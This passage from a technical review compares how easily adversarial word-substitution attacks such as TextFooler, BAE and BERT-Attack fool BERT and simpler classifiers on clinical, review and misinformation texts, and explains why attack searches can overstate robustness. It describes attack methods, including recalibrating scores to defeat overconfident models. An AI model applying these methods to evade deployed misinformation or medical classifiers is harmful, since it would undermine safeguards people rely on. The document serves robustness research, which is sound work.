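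Jin and colleagues also tested transfer, or whether adversarial examples made for one model fool the others. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the full-length film reviews that had fooled the convolutional network and 87.9% of those that had fooled the recurrent network. The convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT, and the recurrent network 85.1%. A researcher who tested the recurrent network only on reviews altered to fool BERT would conclude that it was robust, although a direct attack fools it almost every time. A fair comparison therefore requires a new search for adversarial examples against each model, as in the lung test.

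The pattern holds for newer attacks. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) compared the same three kinds of model on film reviews and news stories. They used BAE, A2T (which ranks words by gradient) and their own attack, GAversary. GAversary keeps a population of altered texts, combines the replacements from pairs of them, adds new replacements and favours the texts that come closest to changing the label. It does not check parts of speech or similarity, and it changed about 20% of the words in the film reviews. BERT's accuracy on those reviews fell from 84.2% to 19.5%, the recurrent network's from 77.9% to 7.0% and the convolutional network's from 76.8% to 5.8%.

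BERT had the highest after-attack accuracy in all six combinations of attack and dataset, but in one of them the attack had a higher success rate against BERT than against the convolutional network. Success rate is the share of a model's correct answers that the attack turns into errors. On news stories, A2T lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 82.9% and the convolutional network's from 91.6% to 82.2%, which gave it a success rate of 12.9% against BERT and 10.2% against the convolutional network. BERT did better on both measures in the other five comparisons with the convolutional network, and in all six with the recurrent one.

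### Changing a single word

TextFooler can replace as many words as necessary, and BERT's advantage might depend on that. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) allowed only one replacement per text in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*. They attacked a recurrent network, BERT and a smaller three-layer version of BERT without pretraining, using 100 business reviews that all three models had classified correctly.

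Their main attack blanks out each word in turn to find the one the model depends on most. It then searches the vocabulary for a replacement that changes the answer while moving the sentence's vector as little as possible. The attack succeeded on 78% of the reviews against the recurrent network, 50% against BERT and 53% against BERT without pretraining. With only 100 reviews, the three-point gap between the two versions of BERT could easily be chance, but the gap between BERT and the recurrent network is too large for that.

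Human raters gave the original label to 69% of the altered reviews made for BERT and 52% of those made for the recurrent network. Random guessing would score 50%, so many of the edits had changed or obscured the opinion in the review. Reviews altered in this way do not meet the definition of an adversarial example. They were more common for the recurrent network, which inflates the attack's success rate against it in the comparison.

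A simpler attack by Hsieh and colleagues avoids much of this problem by taking replacements from a list of synonyms. It fooled the recurrent network on 27% of the reviews, BERT without pretraining on 15% and pretrained BERT on 6%. On sentence pairs, it fooled the recurrent network 63% of the time and pretrained BERT 56%. The ranking is the same as before, though the difference on sentence pairs is small. Pretraining seems to help against this weaker attack, though it made little difference against the main one.

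Hsieh and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation. After they put one common typing error in each sentence, a recurrent network's translation score fell by 46% and a transformer's by 25%. The transformer was not BERT, but the result suggests that attention-based models have some advantage over recurrent networks outside classification too.

### Tests on misinformation

The broadest comparison comes from *BODEGA*, a set of tests for classifiers that judge whether a text is credible. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) reports eight attacks on four tasks: spotting hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. The attacks targeted a small recurrent network trained from scratch, BERT, and two sizes of Gemma, a larger language model from Google.

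When the attacks could push the label in either direction, they changed the recurrent network's answer more often than BERT's in 31 of the 32 combinations of attack and task. The exception was an attack that paraphrases the whole text, which changed BERT's answer on 90% of the claims and the recurrent network's on 75%. That attack preserved so little of the original wording and meaning that its successes are not a fair measure of robustness. The results for TextFooler are closer to the other experiments in this section:

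| Task | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 94% | 92% |
| Propaganda | 85% | 77% |
| False claims | 82% | 70% |
| Rumours | 64% | 41% |

These percentages count every attacked text, including ones the model had misclassified before the attack, so they are not quite attack success rates. The recurrent network was also a weaker classifier than BERT on all four tasks. On propaganda, its F-score was 0.49, compared with 0.64 for BERT. (The F-score combines the share of flagged texts that are really propaganda with the share of propaganda that the model detects, and 1 is perfect.) Jin and colleagues observed that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. BERT's advantage in these tests may therefore partly reflect better classification. In the lung test, by contrast, all three targets were almost equally accurate before the attack.

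*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition to produce adversarial text, adds a fifth task called C19, apparently about COVID-19 misinformation. BERT-Attack changed the recurrent network's prediction on 85% of those texts and BERT's on 74%.

### Text about drug side effects

Mondal's comparison on medical text includes BERT and a simpler neural network. The task is to decide whether a sentence mentions an adverse drug event, meaning harm caused by a medicine. One dataset contains sentences from medical case reports, and the other contains Twitter posts. The simpler model is a hierarchical attention network, a recurrent network that learns how much weight to give each word and sentence. Unlike BERT, it is not a pretrained transformer.

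Mondal attacked the models with TextFooler, BAE and BBAEG, which draws on medical thesauri. The table shows accuracy before any attack, after TextFooler and after BBAEG.

| Texts | Model | Before | After TextFooler | After BBAEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Hierarchical attention network | 83% | 46% | 31% |
| Case reports | BERT | 85% | 59% | 54% |
| Case reports | RoBERTa | 86% | 75% | 70% |
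| Case reports | BioBERT | 87% | 51% | 45% |
| Twitter posts | Hierarchical attention network | 80% | 33% | 36% |
| Twitter posts | BERT | 83% | 52% | 44% |
| Twitter posts | RoBERTa | 82% | 66% | 57% |
| Twitter posts | BioBERT | 86% | 51% | 37% |

On case reports, BBAEG turned 63% of the simpler network's correct answers into errors, compared with 36% of BERT's and 19% of RoBERTa's. RoBERTa was the most robust model on both datasets. BBAEG altered 23% of the words in the case reports to fool RoBERTa, but only 11% to fool the simpler network. RoBERTa shares BERT's architecture, so architecture alone cannot explain these differences.

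On Twitter posts, it is less clear which model is easier to mislead. BBAEG turned 57% of the correct answers from BioBERT, a medical version of BERT, into errors, slightly more than the 55% for the simpler recurrent network. With TextFooler, the recurrent network did much worse, at 59% against 41% for BioBERT. Two studies of the same posts could therefore reach opposite conclusions if each used only one of these attacks.

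BioBERT also lost more accuracy than ordinary BERT under every attack on both datasets. The only BERT model in the lung test was MedBERT, another medical model, so some of its weakness may come from its medical pretraining. Testing ordinary BERT on the same texts could have shown how much.

### Does a larger model resist better?

A hospital could use a smaller version of BERT if smaller models were generally safer. In *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*, Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024) tested whether they are by running BERT-Attack on 1,000 film reviews. They compared BERT-large (340 million parameters) with five smaller versions and limited the attack to the three most important words in each review.

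Under attack, BERT-large lost 40% of its original accuracy, while Tiny-BERT, with 4.4 million parameters, lost 87%. Smaller models generally lost more, with DistilBERT losing 63%, BERT-medium 65% and BERT-mini 72%. The exception was BERT-base, which lost 76% even though it is larger than those three. The attack took its replacement words from BERT-base, which may have made that model an unusually easy target. The small models are still pretrained transformers, so these results are weak evidence about random forests. They do show that making BERT smaller is no substitute for switching to a different kind of classifier, and probably makes the problem worse.

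Models larger than BERT were not reliably harder to mislead either. In the BODEGA tests, an attack's score on each text is the product of three numbers: 1 or 0 for whether the label changed, the similarity in meaning, and the similarity in spelling. A higher average means the attack changes more labels with less visible edits. When the goal was to make false claims pass as true, the best attack scored 0.41 against BERT, 0.50 against the two-billion-parameter Gemma, 0.52 against the seven-billion-parameter version and 0.59 against the recurrent network. On hyperpartisan news, however, the larger Gemma was by far the most robust, at 0.31 compared with 0.57 for BERT.

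Those scores use the most successful attack against each model, and the ranking can change when the models are compared on a single attack. When TextFooler could change the label in either direction, it fooled the smaller Gemma less often than BERT on three of the four tasks. BERT therefore ranks between the weakest and strongest pretrained models, and its rank depends as much on the attack as on its size.

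### Are models that ignore word order safer?

The random forest in the lung test uses word vectors but not word order, which may help it resist replacements that keep a similar vector. But simplicity alone does not make a model safe. In earlier work, TextBugger fooled logistic regression, another model of this kind, on film reviews at least 80% of the time. That attack also misspells words, so the figure is not directly comparable with the random forest's.

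In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) give an example with a small neural network that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of word vectors and was trained to resist synonym replacements in the test sentences. They changed "grease" to "musicals" in the film review "resembles a bad high school production of grease", and the classifier rated the changed review 60% likely to be negative. When they also replaced "bad" with "unhealthy", the classifier rated the review 67% likely to be positive.

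Changing "grease" to "musicals" alters the meaning, so the new review is another plausible review rather than an adversarial example of the original. Zhang and colleagues call it a vulnerable example because the model gives different answers when one word in it is swapped for another that the model should treat as a synonym. They also searched for vulnerable examples near the test sentences of convolutional networks and transformers trained to resist attacks. Standard attacks succeeded against those models between 23.0% and 71.6% of the time, but the new search found a vulnerable example for about 96% of the test sentences, changing 1.3 words on average.

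This limits what a hospital can conclude from the random forest's 27.63%. The figure measures resistance on only 1,000 texts, and slightly different descriptions of the same conditions might be much easier to attack. The same concern applies to BERT, but it weakens a claim that a model is robust more than a finding that it is vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one successful example.

### Which simpler models does the claim cover?

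The table gives one or two results from each direct comparison with a simpler model. The percentages are attack success rates except for the BODEGA row, which counts all attacked texts. Rates from different rows are not comparable because the attacks and texts differ.

| Comparison | Texts and attack | Simpler model | Success against simpler model | Success against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maulana and colleagues | Lung descriptions, TextFooler | Random forest | 28% | 85% (MedBERT) |
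| Maulana and colleagues | Lung descriptions, TextFooler | Stacked ensemble | 5% | 85% (MedBERT) |
| Jin and colleagues | Five datasets, TextFooler | Convolutional network | 84–100% | 80–93% |
| Jin and colleagues | Five datasets, TextFooler | Recurrent network | 83–100% | 80–93% |
| Singh and colleagues | Film reviews, GAversary | Convolutional network | 92% | 77% |
| Singh and colleagues | Film reviews, GAversary | Recurrent network | 91% | 77% |
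| Hsieh and colleagues | Business reviews, one synonym | Recurrent network | 27% | 6% |
| *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* | Four misinformation tasks, TextFooler | Recurrent network | 64–94% | 41–92% |
| Mondal | Case reports, BBAEG | Hierarchical attention network | 63% | 36% |
| Mondal | Twitter posts, BBAEG | Hierarchical attention network | 55% | 47% |

The claim that BERT is easier to mislead applies only to comparisons with a random forest and a stacked ensemble on the lung descriptions. Convolutional and recurrent networks were easier to fool than BERT in almost every comparison. Maulana and colleagues label their random forest "traditional machine learning", which is too broad because they also trained logistic regression, a support vector machine, naive Bayes and XGBoost but did not attack any of these on its own. It is still unknown whether BERT is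 weaker than those four, or how any of these models would rank on real clinical notes.

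## Why might one changed word move BERT more than a simpler model?

In the test on lung descriptions, TextFooler's success rate was 85% against MedBERT and 28% against a random forest. Maulana and colleagues did not test why. BERT may be more vulnerable because of the way attention spreads the effect of a changed word, because it relies on a few cue words, because rare words break into unfamiliar pieces, or because of fine-tuning. Or the forest may be no safer, and the attack simply failed to find the word changes that would fool it. This last explanation has the best experimental support, although most of the evidence comes from images and from other kinds of model. Any explanation based on a weakness in BERT must also fit the finding that BERT usually resists attack better than convolutional and recurrent networks do.

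### The arithmetic of a single swap

A model that averages word vectors dilutes each word. If a text has $n$ words and an attack replaces a word with vector $v$ by a word with vector $v'$, the average $a$ moves by

$$a' - a = \frac{v' - v}{n}$$

Replacing one word in a 40-word text, a typical length for the lung descriptions, moves the average vector by a fortieth of the difference between the two words' vectors. If every vector has length 1 and the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the cut-off in the TextFooler paper, that difference has length √(2 − 2 × 0.7), or about 0.77. The average then moves by about 0.019. Even if the two vectors were exactly opposite, it would move by only 0.05.

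The effect of a 0.019 movement depends on what the classifier does with the average. A linear classifier multiplies the average by learned weights, and training can make those weights large because the averages of different texts lie close together. If the weight vector has length 100, a movement of 0.019 can change the log-odds (the total that the sigmoid function turns into a probability) by up to 1.9. That is enough to lower a probability from 0.80 to 0.37. The 0.7 cut-off also applies to TextFooler's own word vectors, and the same two words may lie further apart in the classifier's vectors.

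Logistic regression on word counts doesn't dilute words at all. One swap removes the old word's weight from the log-odds and adds the new word's weight:

$$\Delta\,\text{log-odds} = w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}$$

This formula does not include the length of the text. Suppose "swelling" has a weight of 1.5, "puffiness" is missing from the model's word list and so contributes zero, and the log-odds of heart failure start at 1.2. Replacing "swelling" with "puffiness" lowers the log-odds to −0.3 and the probability from 0.77 to 0.43. The same swap changes the log-odds by the same amount in every note, so its effect is easy to predict, but it can still be large enough to change the answer.

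BERT has no comparable formula. Changing a word changes its query, key and value, which alters how much all the other tokens attend to it and what information they receive from it. The vectors of all the tokens are therefore different after the first layer, and the next eleven layers work on those changed vectors.

One measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the output never moves more than $L$ times as far as the input. Averaging has such a constant, but *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the standard form of attention, which BERT uses, does not. When one token's vector is zero, the output's sensitivity to that token grows with the spread of the other tokens' vectors, and nothing limits that spread. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that attention does obey a limit if its inputs stay within a fixed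 region, but that the known limits rise with the number of tokens and the size of their vectors. A longer text therefore weakens the guarantee for attention, whereas it reduces the effect of one changed word on an average.

These theorems concern the worst case over all possible inputs. BERT has a finite vocabulary and rescales its vectors in every layer, so its real inputs are bounded. Swapping one word may change a particular BERT classifier's output very little, even though nobody can guarantee this in advance.

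TextFooler fooled the convolutional network that Jin and colleagues attacked more often than it fooled BERT on all five datasets. In that network, one changed word falls inside at most 12 windows, which span three, four or five words, and the filter scores from all other windows stay the same. Limiting a word's effect to nearby windows did not make the network robust, perhaps because the network keeps only the highest score from each filter and a single window can supply that score.

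The arithmetic is proved for averages and word counts, but it has been only partly tested as an explanation of BERT's weakness. Maulana and colleagues did not measure how far a typical swap moved each model. They also did not say how they combined the word vectors of a text, so the forest may not have used an average.

### Reliance on a few cue words

A classifier may base its answer on a few words that appeared alongside a label in the training data. If the model has learned to associate "heart failure" with the word "swelling" rather than with the symptom, changing the word to "puffiness" removes the evidence it relied on, even though a doctor would understand both words to mean the same thing.

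The effect of replacing one word depends on how the model distributes weight across words. For example, two word-count models might both start at log-odds of 2.5, a probability of 0.92. One gives a weight of 1 to each of "swelling", "breath" and "legs", and the other gives a weight of 3 to "swelling" alone. Replacing "swelling" with a word that carries no weight lowers the first model's probability to 0.82 and the second's to 0.38.

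Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, observed this effect in images of handwritten digits. They trained logistic regression with two different penalties, one that pushed most weights to zero and one that kept all the weights small. Both versions had a test error of 1.5%, but the version with mostly zero weights was much easier to fool, which they attribute to the large weights it placed on a few pixels. This is good evidence that concentrated weights make a linear model brittle, but it does not show that BERT concentrates its evidence more than a random forest does.

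For language models the evidence is less direct. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, concludes that they often depend on surface patterns. It cites a test of sixteen reading-comprehension models in which experimenters added a sentence that shared keywords with the question but did not answer it. The average score fell from 75% to 36%, and to 7% when the added words did not have to be grammatical. The review also cites a test in which adding the nonsense phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" to texts cut accuracy on sentiment from 85% to below 30%. The reading-comprehension models predate BERT, however, so that test shows that other kinds of network have the same weakness.

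Tiwari and Zhang describe research that treats the words an attack targets as a source of spurious correlation between text and label. One remedy is to replace these keywords with synonyms in the training data. Tiwari and Zhang warn that an incomplete list of keywords can introduce new spurious correlations. A hospital that trained its model on "puffiness" and "edema" but left out "swollen" might only shift the problem to a different word.

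Reliance on cue words has been partly tested as a reason why text classifiers fail in general. In the earlier experiments, attacks that rank words by importance before changing them did far better than random ones, so a small share of the words carries much of the evidence. But the same was true of logistic regression and of convolutional and recurrent networks. It is still conjecture that this reliance explains why BERT should do worse than a random forest. A test could compare how unevenly importance scores are spread across the words of the same notes in both models.

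### Rare replacements that split into pieces

For a model with a fixed list of words, replacing a word with a rare synonym usually has the same effect as deleting the word. BERT splits the synonym into several pieces, which may have appeared mostly in unrelated words. The swap therefore removes the old evidence and adds new, possibly misleading evidence.

When a changed word splits into four tokens instead of one, every later token also moves three places along and gets a different position vector. In a text close to the 512-token limit, up to three tokens are cut off the end.

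In the lung test, MedBERT was much harder to fool when the replacements came from a masked language model, which would fit this explanation. Such a model usually proposes words that are single tokens in its own vocabulary, which a BERT classifier has probably learned well, while TextFooler's synonym list can include rare words. But the modified attack may simply have offered worse replacements. BERT-Attack also fools BERT very often with replacements from a masked language model, so rare words are not necessary for fooling BERT.

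The subword explanation is conjecture. An experimenter could test it by giving an attack two lists of synonyms equally close to the original words, one of words that BERT's tokenizer keeps whole and one of words it splits. The explanation would gain support if the split words fooled BERT more often than the whole words did, but the two lists fooled a word-vector model equally often.

### Does fine-tuning weaken BERT?

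Fine-tuning could make BERT more brittle by discarding knowledge from pretraining that isn't needed to predict the labels. If "swelling" predicts the label well enough, fine-tuning doesn't force the model to keep treating "puffiness" and "swelling" the same way.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, looked for such an effect in models shared publicly on Hugging Face. They collected 45,688 text classifiers and traced which ones were fine-tuned from another. From these they chose ten pairs, each with an upstream model and a downstream model fine-tuned from it, and attacked both models with six methods, including TextFooler, TextBugger and HotFlip. They used 100 texts from each of four sets of film and product reviews.

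The attacks succeeded more often against the fine-tuned model in all eight pairs with BERT's architecture. The average rise was 16.84 percentage points according to the figures in the body of the paper, but 12.60% according to the abstract. In the other two pairs, which use the ELECTRA architecture, the attacks succeeded less often after fine-tuning.

ELECTRA is pretrained differently. A small network replaces some of the words in a text, and the main model learns to identify the replacements. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is similar enough to an attack to teach the model some resistance. This is plausible, but two pairs of models are too few to test it, and one pair was built for Malay and English text, although the test reviews were all in English.

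The BERT results have larger problems. The upstream models were already fine-tuned classifiers, so the experiment compares one round of fine-tuning with two and cannot show whether the first round weakens BERT. Three of the eight pairs also share an upstream model, the financial sentiment classifier FinBERT, so they are not independent.

The test texts also suit some models much better than others. Qin and colleagues used English reviews even on models for Japanese and Spanish. The two largest rises, of more than 30 and more than 35 points, came from pairs whose downstream models' names suggest they were built for tasks other than sentiment. One detects harassment in Spanish tweets, and the other sorts financial text by environmental, social and governance topics. It is unclear what a wrong answer means when such a model classifies a film review. If its accuracy was near chance before the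 attack, we can learn little about its robustness from a high error rate afterwards.

The fine-tuning explanation is therefore only weakly tested. A cleaner experiment would train two classifiers from the same pretrained BERT on the same notes, updating all the parameters in one and only the output layer in the other. If the fully fine-tuned classifier were easier to fool at equal accuracy, fine-tuning would be the likely cause.

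### Why pretraining should help

BERT's pretraining is a good reason to expect it to be more robust than a simpler model. Doctors write "swelling", "edema" and "puffiness" in similar sentences, so a model that has learned to predict words from billions of examples should represent them similarly. A classifier built on those representations could treat all three alike even if its labelled notes contained only one of them. Logistic regression on word counts can't do this, because it learns a separate weight for each word from the labelled notes alone.

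Some results support this. When Hsieh and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in business reviews, the attack succeeded less than half as often against pretrained BERT as against BERT without pretraining. Mondal and Jagtap report that RoBERTa, which had broader pretraining than BERT, copes better with text that differs from its training data, though such text is not a deliberate attack. RoBERTa was also the most robust model in the tests on drug side effects.

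The argument is weaker against the random forest in the lung test, because the forest's word vectors also gave it information about synonyms. Pretraining can also place opposites such as "worsening" and "improving" close together, and fine-tuning must separate them if the label depends on the difference. That could separate some synonyms too, but this is speculation. Comparisons of models with and without pretraining have partly tested its benefit. A direct test would measure the distance between synonyms inside BERT before and after fine-tuning, and check whether the pairs that move apart are the ones that fool the classifier.

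### Does the random forest only look robust?

TextFooler uses small changes in the classifier's score to rank words and choose replacements. A random forest's score moves in steps, so these small changes may not appear, even if the forest is no harder to fool.

In this invented example, a forest of three trees classifies notes by $x$, one of the numbers in the averaged word vector. The trees vote for heart failure if $x$ is above 0.300, 0.310 and 0.325 respectively, and the score is the share of trees that do. A note starts at $x = 0.350$, and each synonym swap lowers $x$ by 0.015. For comparison, the last column shows a smooth model whose score is the sigmoid of 60 × ($x$ − 0.31).

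| Words replaced | $x$ | Trees voting for heart failure | Forest's score | Smooth model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.335 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.305 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Three replacements together change the predictions of both models. TextFooler finds them easily against the smooth model, because each one lowers the score and is kept. Against the forest, no single replacement lowers the score, so the attack keeps none of them and fails, even though a three-word adversarial example exists. Ranking words by deletion has the same problem. If no deletion moves $x$ across a threshold, every word has an importance score of zero and the ranking is arbitrary.

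Real forests are less extreme. They often have 100 trees or more, so the score can change in steps of about one percentage point, and changing some words will cross a threshold in at least one tree. TextFooler fooled the lung forest on 276 texts, so some word changes must have moved the forest's score on those texts.

Maulana and colleagues print a failed attack that may be an example of a flat score. TextFooler made no changes to a description that included "difficulty breathing", "i feel better than before" and "chest pain". They conclude that the attack found no words it could change. But in another failed attack in the same table, it replaced "feel", "better", "breathing", "little", "cough" and "pain", all of which also appear in the unchanged text. The attack's filters depend on context, so they may have rejected every candidate in the unchanged text. It is at least as likely that replacements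 were available and none lowered the score. Maulana and colleagues don't identify the model behind either example, so the unchanged text is consistent with a flat score but doesn't prove one.

### Better searches against trees

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that tree models are as easy to compromise as neural networks, and that attacks on them had received little study because trees have no gradients to follow.

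Kantchelian and colleagues avoided the problem with an exact search. They wrote each tree's rules as a set of equations and inequalities, then used a solver to find the smallest change to the input that would flip the answer. They compared seven models trained to tell a handwritten 2 from a handwritten 6, including a random forest of 80 trees, boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression, on 100 images that all seven had classified correctly. The forest misclassified only 0.20% of ordinary test images, but it and the boosted trees were the easiest models to fool by all four measures of the size of a change.

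That ranking is the reverse of the one in the lung test, but the comparison was slightly unfair to the trees. The solver is guaranteed to find the smallest possible change for the trees, while the search used on the neural network was approximate and may have missed smaller changes. With an equally thorough search, the network might have looked weaker.

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, measured how much a poor search for adversarial examples can overstate a tree model's robustness. They studied random forests and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. In both, the output stays the same throughout a region of inputs and jumps at its edge. A search that changes one input number at a time can get stuck inside such a region, because reaching a different leaf of a tree often requires changing several numbers together.

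Their own attack uses the leaves instead of the score. For any input, it lists the leaf that the input reaches in each tree. It starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, changes one leaf in the list at a time, and keeps a change if the answer is still wrong and the input has moved closer to the original. On images of handwritten digits, the one-number-at-a-time search needed changes averaging 0.229 in size to fool boosted trees, while the leaf search needed 0.108, so the weaker search made the model look about twice as robust.

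Standard black-box attacks did worse still. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh compared several attacks with the exact solution on digit images, using a model with 200 trees for each digit. They measured the size of a change by the pixel that changed most. Their leaf search needed a change 2.07 times the true minimum, whereas two standard attacks that use only the predicted label needed 8.36 and 13.93 times. The leaf search took 0.24 seconds per image and the exact solver 375 seconds, so a thorough test of a forest can be fast.

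These results do not transfer directly to text. An attacker can set each pixel of an image separately, but replacing a word changes all the numbers in the averaged vector at once, by amounts the attacker cannot choose. Some inputs that a forest misclassifies may be impossible to produce with any sequence of real synonyms, so the forest in the lung test could be robust to word substitution even if forests are fragile on images. The experiments still show that a failed greedy search is poor evidence of robustness in a tree model.

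### Overconfident classifiers

Poor calibration can similarly hide a neural network's weaknesses. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied text classifiers whose confidence does not match their accuracy. A calibrated model is right nine times out of ten when it gives 90% confidence, while a miscalibrated one might give 99.99% for almost everything.

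They made models overconfident on purpose with a setting named the temperature, $T$. A classifier computes a raw score $l_c$ for each label $c$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,l_i/T}}$$

A temperature well below 1 pushes the top probability towards 100%. It never changes which label is most probable, so the model gives the same answers and is just as easy to fool.

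The attack, however, can no longer use importance scores to choose which words to change. Suppose the log-odds of the correct label are 6, and deleting a word lowers them to 5. The probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.9933, so the attack gives the word an importance score of 0.0042. At a temperature of 0.1, the log-odds become 60 and 50. Both probabilities are then so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to 1, and the importance score is zero.

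The table shows accuracy in percent after a TextFooler attack on three pretrained transformers. DeBERTa is a more recent relative of BERT.

| Model | Texts | Ordinary confidence | Overconfident version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film reviews | 21.0 | 45.8 |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 17.0 | 53.6 |
| DeBERTa | Film reviews | 17.8 | 54.4 |
| DeBERTa | Emotions in tweets | 5.8 | 16.6 |
| DeBERTa | News topics | 31.6 | 84.8 |

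Raina and colleagues then showed that the gain was an illusion. An attacker who can see the raw scores can rescale them with a temperature that makes the confidence realistic, use the rescaled scores to search for adversarial examples, and submit those examples to the original model. On film reviews, this lowered the overconfident DeBERTa's accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 17.8%, the same as the ordinary version's.

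Overconfidence can also arise by accident. One training setting, which rescales every update to the same size, raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%, and recalibration lowered it to 18.8%. Two hospitals could fine-tune the same model on the same notes and measure very different robustness because of a setting that neither chose for security.

Ordinary fine-tuned BERT classifiers do not seem to get much of this false protection. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextFooler on every test text in a set of film reviews, and BERT's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 6.6%. In the lung test, MedBERT's near-perfect accuracy may well have come with extreme confidence. That would have made MedBERT look more robust than it was, so miscalibration cannot explain why it did worst, and its true weakness may be greater than 85%.

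### Tests that would separate real from apparent robustness

Adversarial examples transferred from another model avoid the problem of a flat score. An experimenter could search for them using a smooth model trained on the same word vectors, then test them on the forest. If the forest failed on many more texts than under direct attack, its resistance would be largely an illusion. Passing this test would be much weaker evidence that the resistance is real, because examples made for one model often fail on another. Raina and colleagues found this with a DeBERTa model whose training had made it overconfident. Its accuracy was 56.5% under direct attack and 52.5% on transferred examples, but only 18.4% when the attack used recalibrated scores.

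A stronger search could keep replacements that do not change the score, or try two or three replacements together. It could also start from a heavily altered text that the forest already misclassifies and restore the original words one by one while the forest still misclassifies the text. This method applies the leaf search's strategy to words and needs only the predicted label.

Calibration helps the attacker with MedBERT but not with a forest. Rescaling spreads out scores bunched near 100%, but if 97 of 100 trees vote for a label both before and after a deletion, the two scores remain equal at any temperature. For a forest, the attacker needs a finer measure, such as the distance from each number in the text's vector to the nearest threshold in the trees.

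Maulana and colleagues report none of these tests. Their two attacks use the same greedy search and differ only in where the replacement words come from, so the fact that both attacks rank the models the same way can't show whether the search was adequate. The team could also have counted how often the forest's importance scores were exactly zero, since TextFooler already computes those scores.

The pattern across studies gives some reason to suspect that the difference between smooth and stepped scores matters. BERT is usually harder to fool than convolutional and recurrent networks, which have smooth scores. It lost clearly only to a random forest, whose score moves in steps, and to a stacked ensemble. Judging by the accuracy figures, the ensemble combined the random forest, XGBoost and the support vector machine. The first two are made of trees, so the ensemble's score probably moves in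 steps too. However, the lung descriptions differ in many ways from the texts in the other studies, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

The most informative experiment would be to run TextFooler against the logistic regression on FastText vectors that Maulana and colleagues have already trained. That model was as accurate as the random forest, and it has a smooth score. If TextFooler failed against it as often as against the forest, the protection would probably be real, and the word vectors would be its likely source. If TextFooler fooled it as easily as it fooled MedBERT, the forest's advantage would have to come from its trees, and a stronger search would be needed to test whether that advantage was real.

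## Do the altered texts still mean the same thing?

An attack exposes a fault in a classifier only if the correct label for the text has not changed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a BERT classifier that rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but as positive when "films" replaced "film". The extra letter doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, so this attack does expose a fault. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, includes one that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in "the acting is amateurish". The classifier changed its answer from negative to positive and was right both times, but the collection still counts the attack as a success.

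Published success rates include both kinds of case, and researchers disagree widely about the proportions.

### Do readers keep the label?

Jin and colleagues report the most favourable results for TextFooler. They mixed 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered sentence pairs with the originals, and two native English speakers labelled each set. The labels for the original and altered texts matched for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. The judges also rated each altered text as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to its original. The ratings averaged 0.91 for the film reviews and 0.86 for the sentence pairs.

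These agreement rates come from samples of 100, so they could be off by five to seven points or more. Only the sentence pairs came from an attack on BERT, while the film reviews came from an attack on a recurrent network.

The lower figure for sentence pairs is probably the better guide to medicine, because the labels on those pairs depend on exact facts. Jin and colleagues point out that "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not. The same swap would rarely matter in a film review.

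A larger survey supports their result for TextFooler but not for some other attacks. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 adults to judge reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks on DistilBERT. The table shows how often participants gave the correct label.

| Texts | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
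| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% |

Participants mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so TextFooler raised the error rate by only about three percentage points, which is not statistically significant. On reviews altered by BAE, they did little better than guessing. BAE's sentences often express a different opinion from the original, though they may read more smoothly than TextFooler's.

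Asthana and colleagues found much lower agreement. Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts, and 67.6% of the texts kept their original label. The share was about 81% for abusive comments but only about half for opinions. Among texts altered by TextFooler, 74% to 82% of abusive comments and 41% to 54% of opinions kept their label, all below the 85.9% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

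The scoring may explain part of this gap. Workers rated reviews on a five-point scale, and a positive review kept its label only if the median rating was above 3, so a median of exactly 3 counted as a changed label. DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, kept the label in just 58% of short film reviews, although a misspelling such as "aateurish" hardly changes the opinion a review expresses. The results also include no ratings of unaltered texts for comparison. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues does, so it gives the better estimate for reviews.

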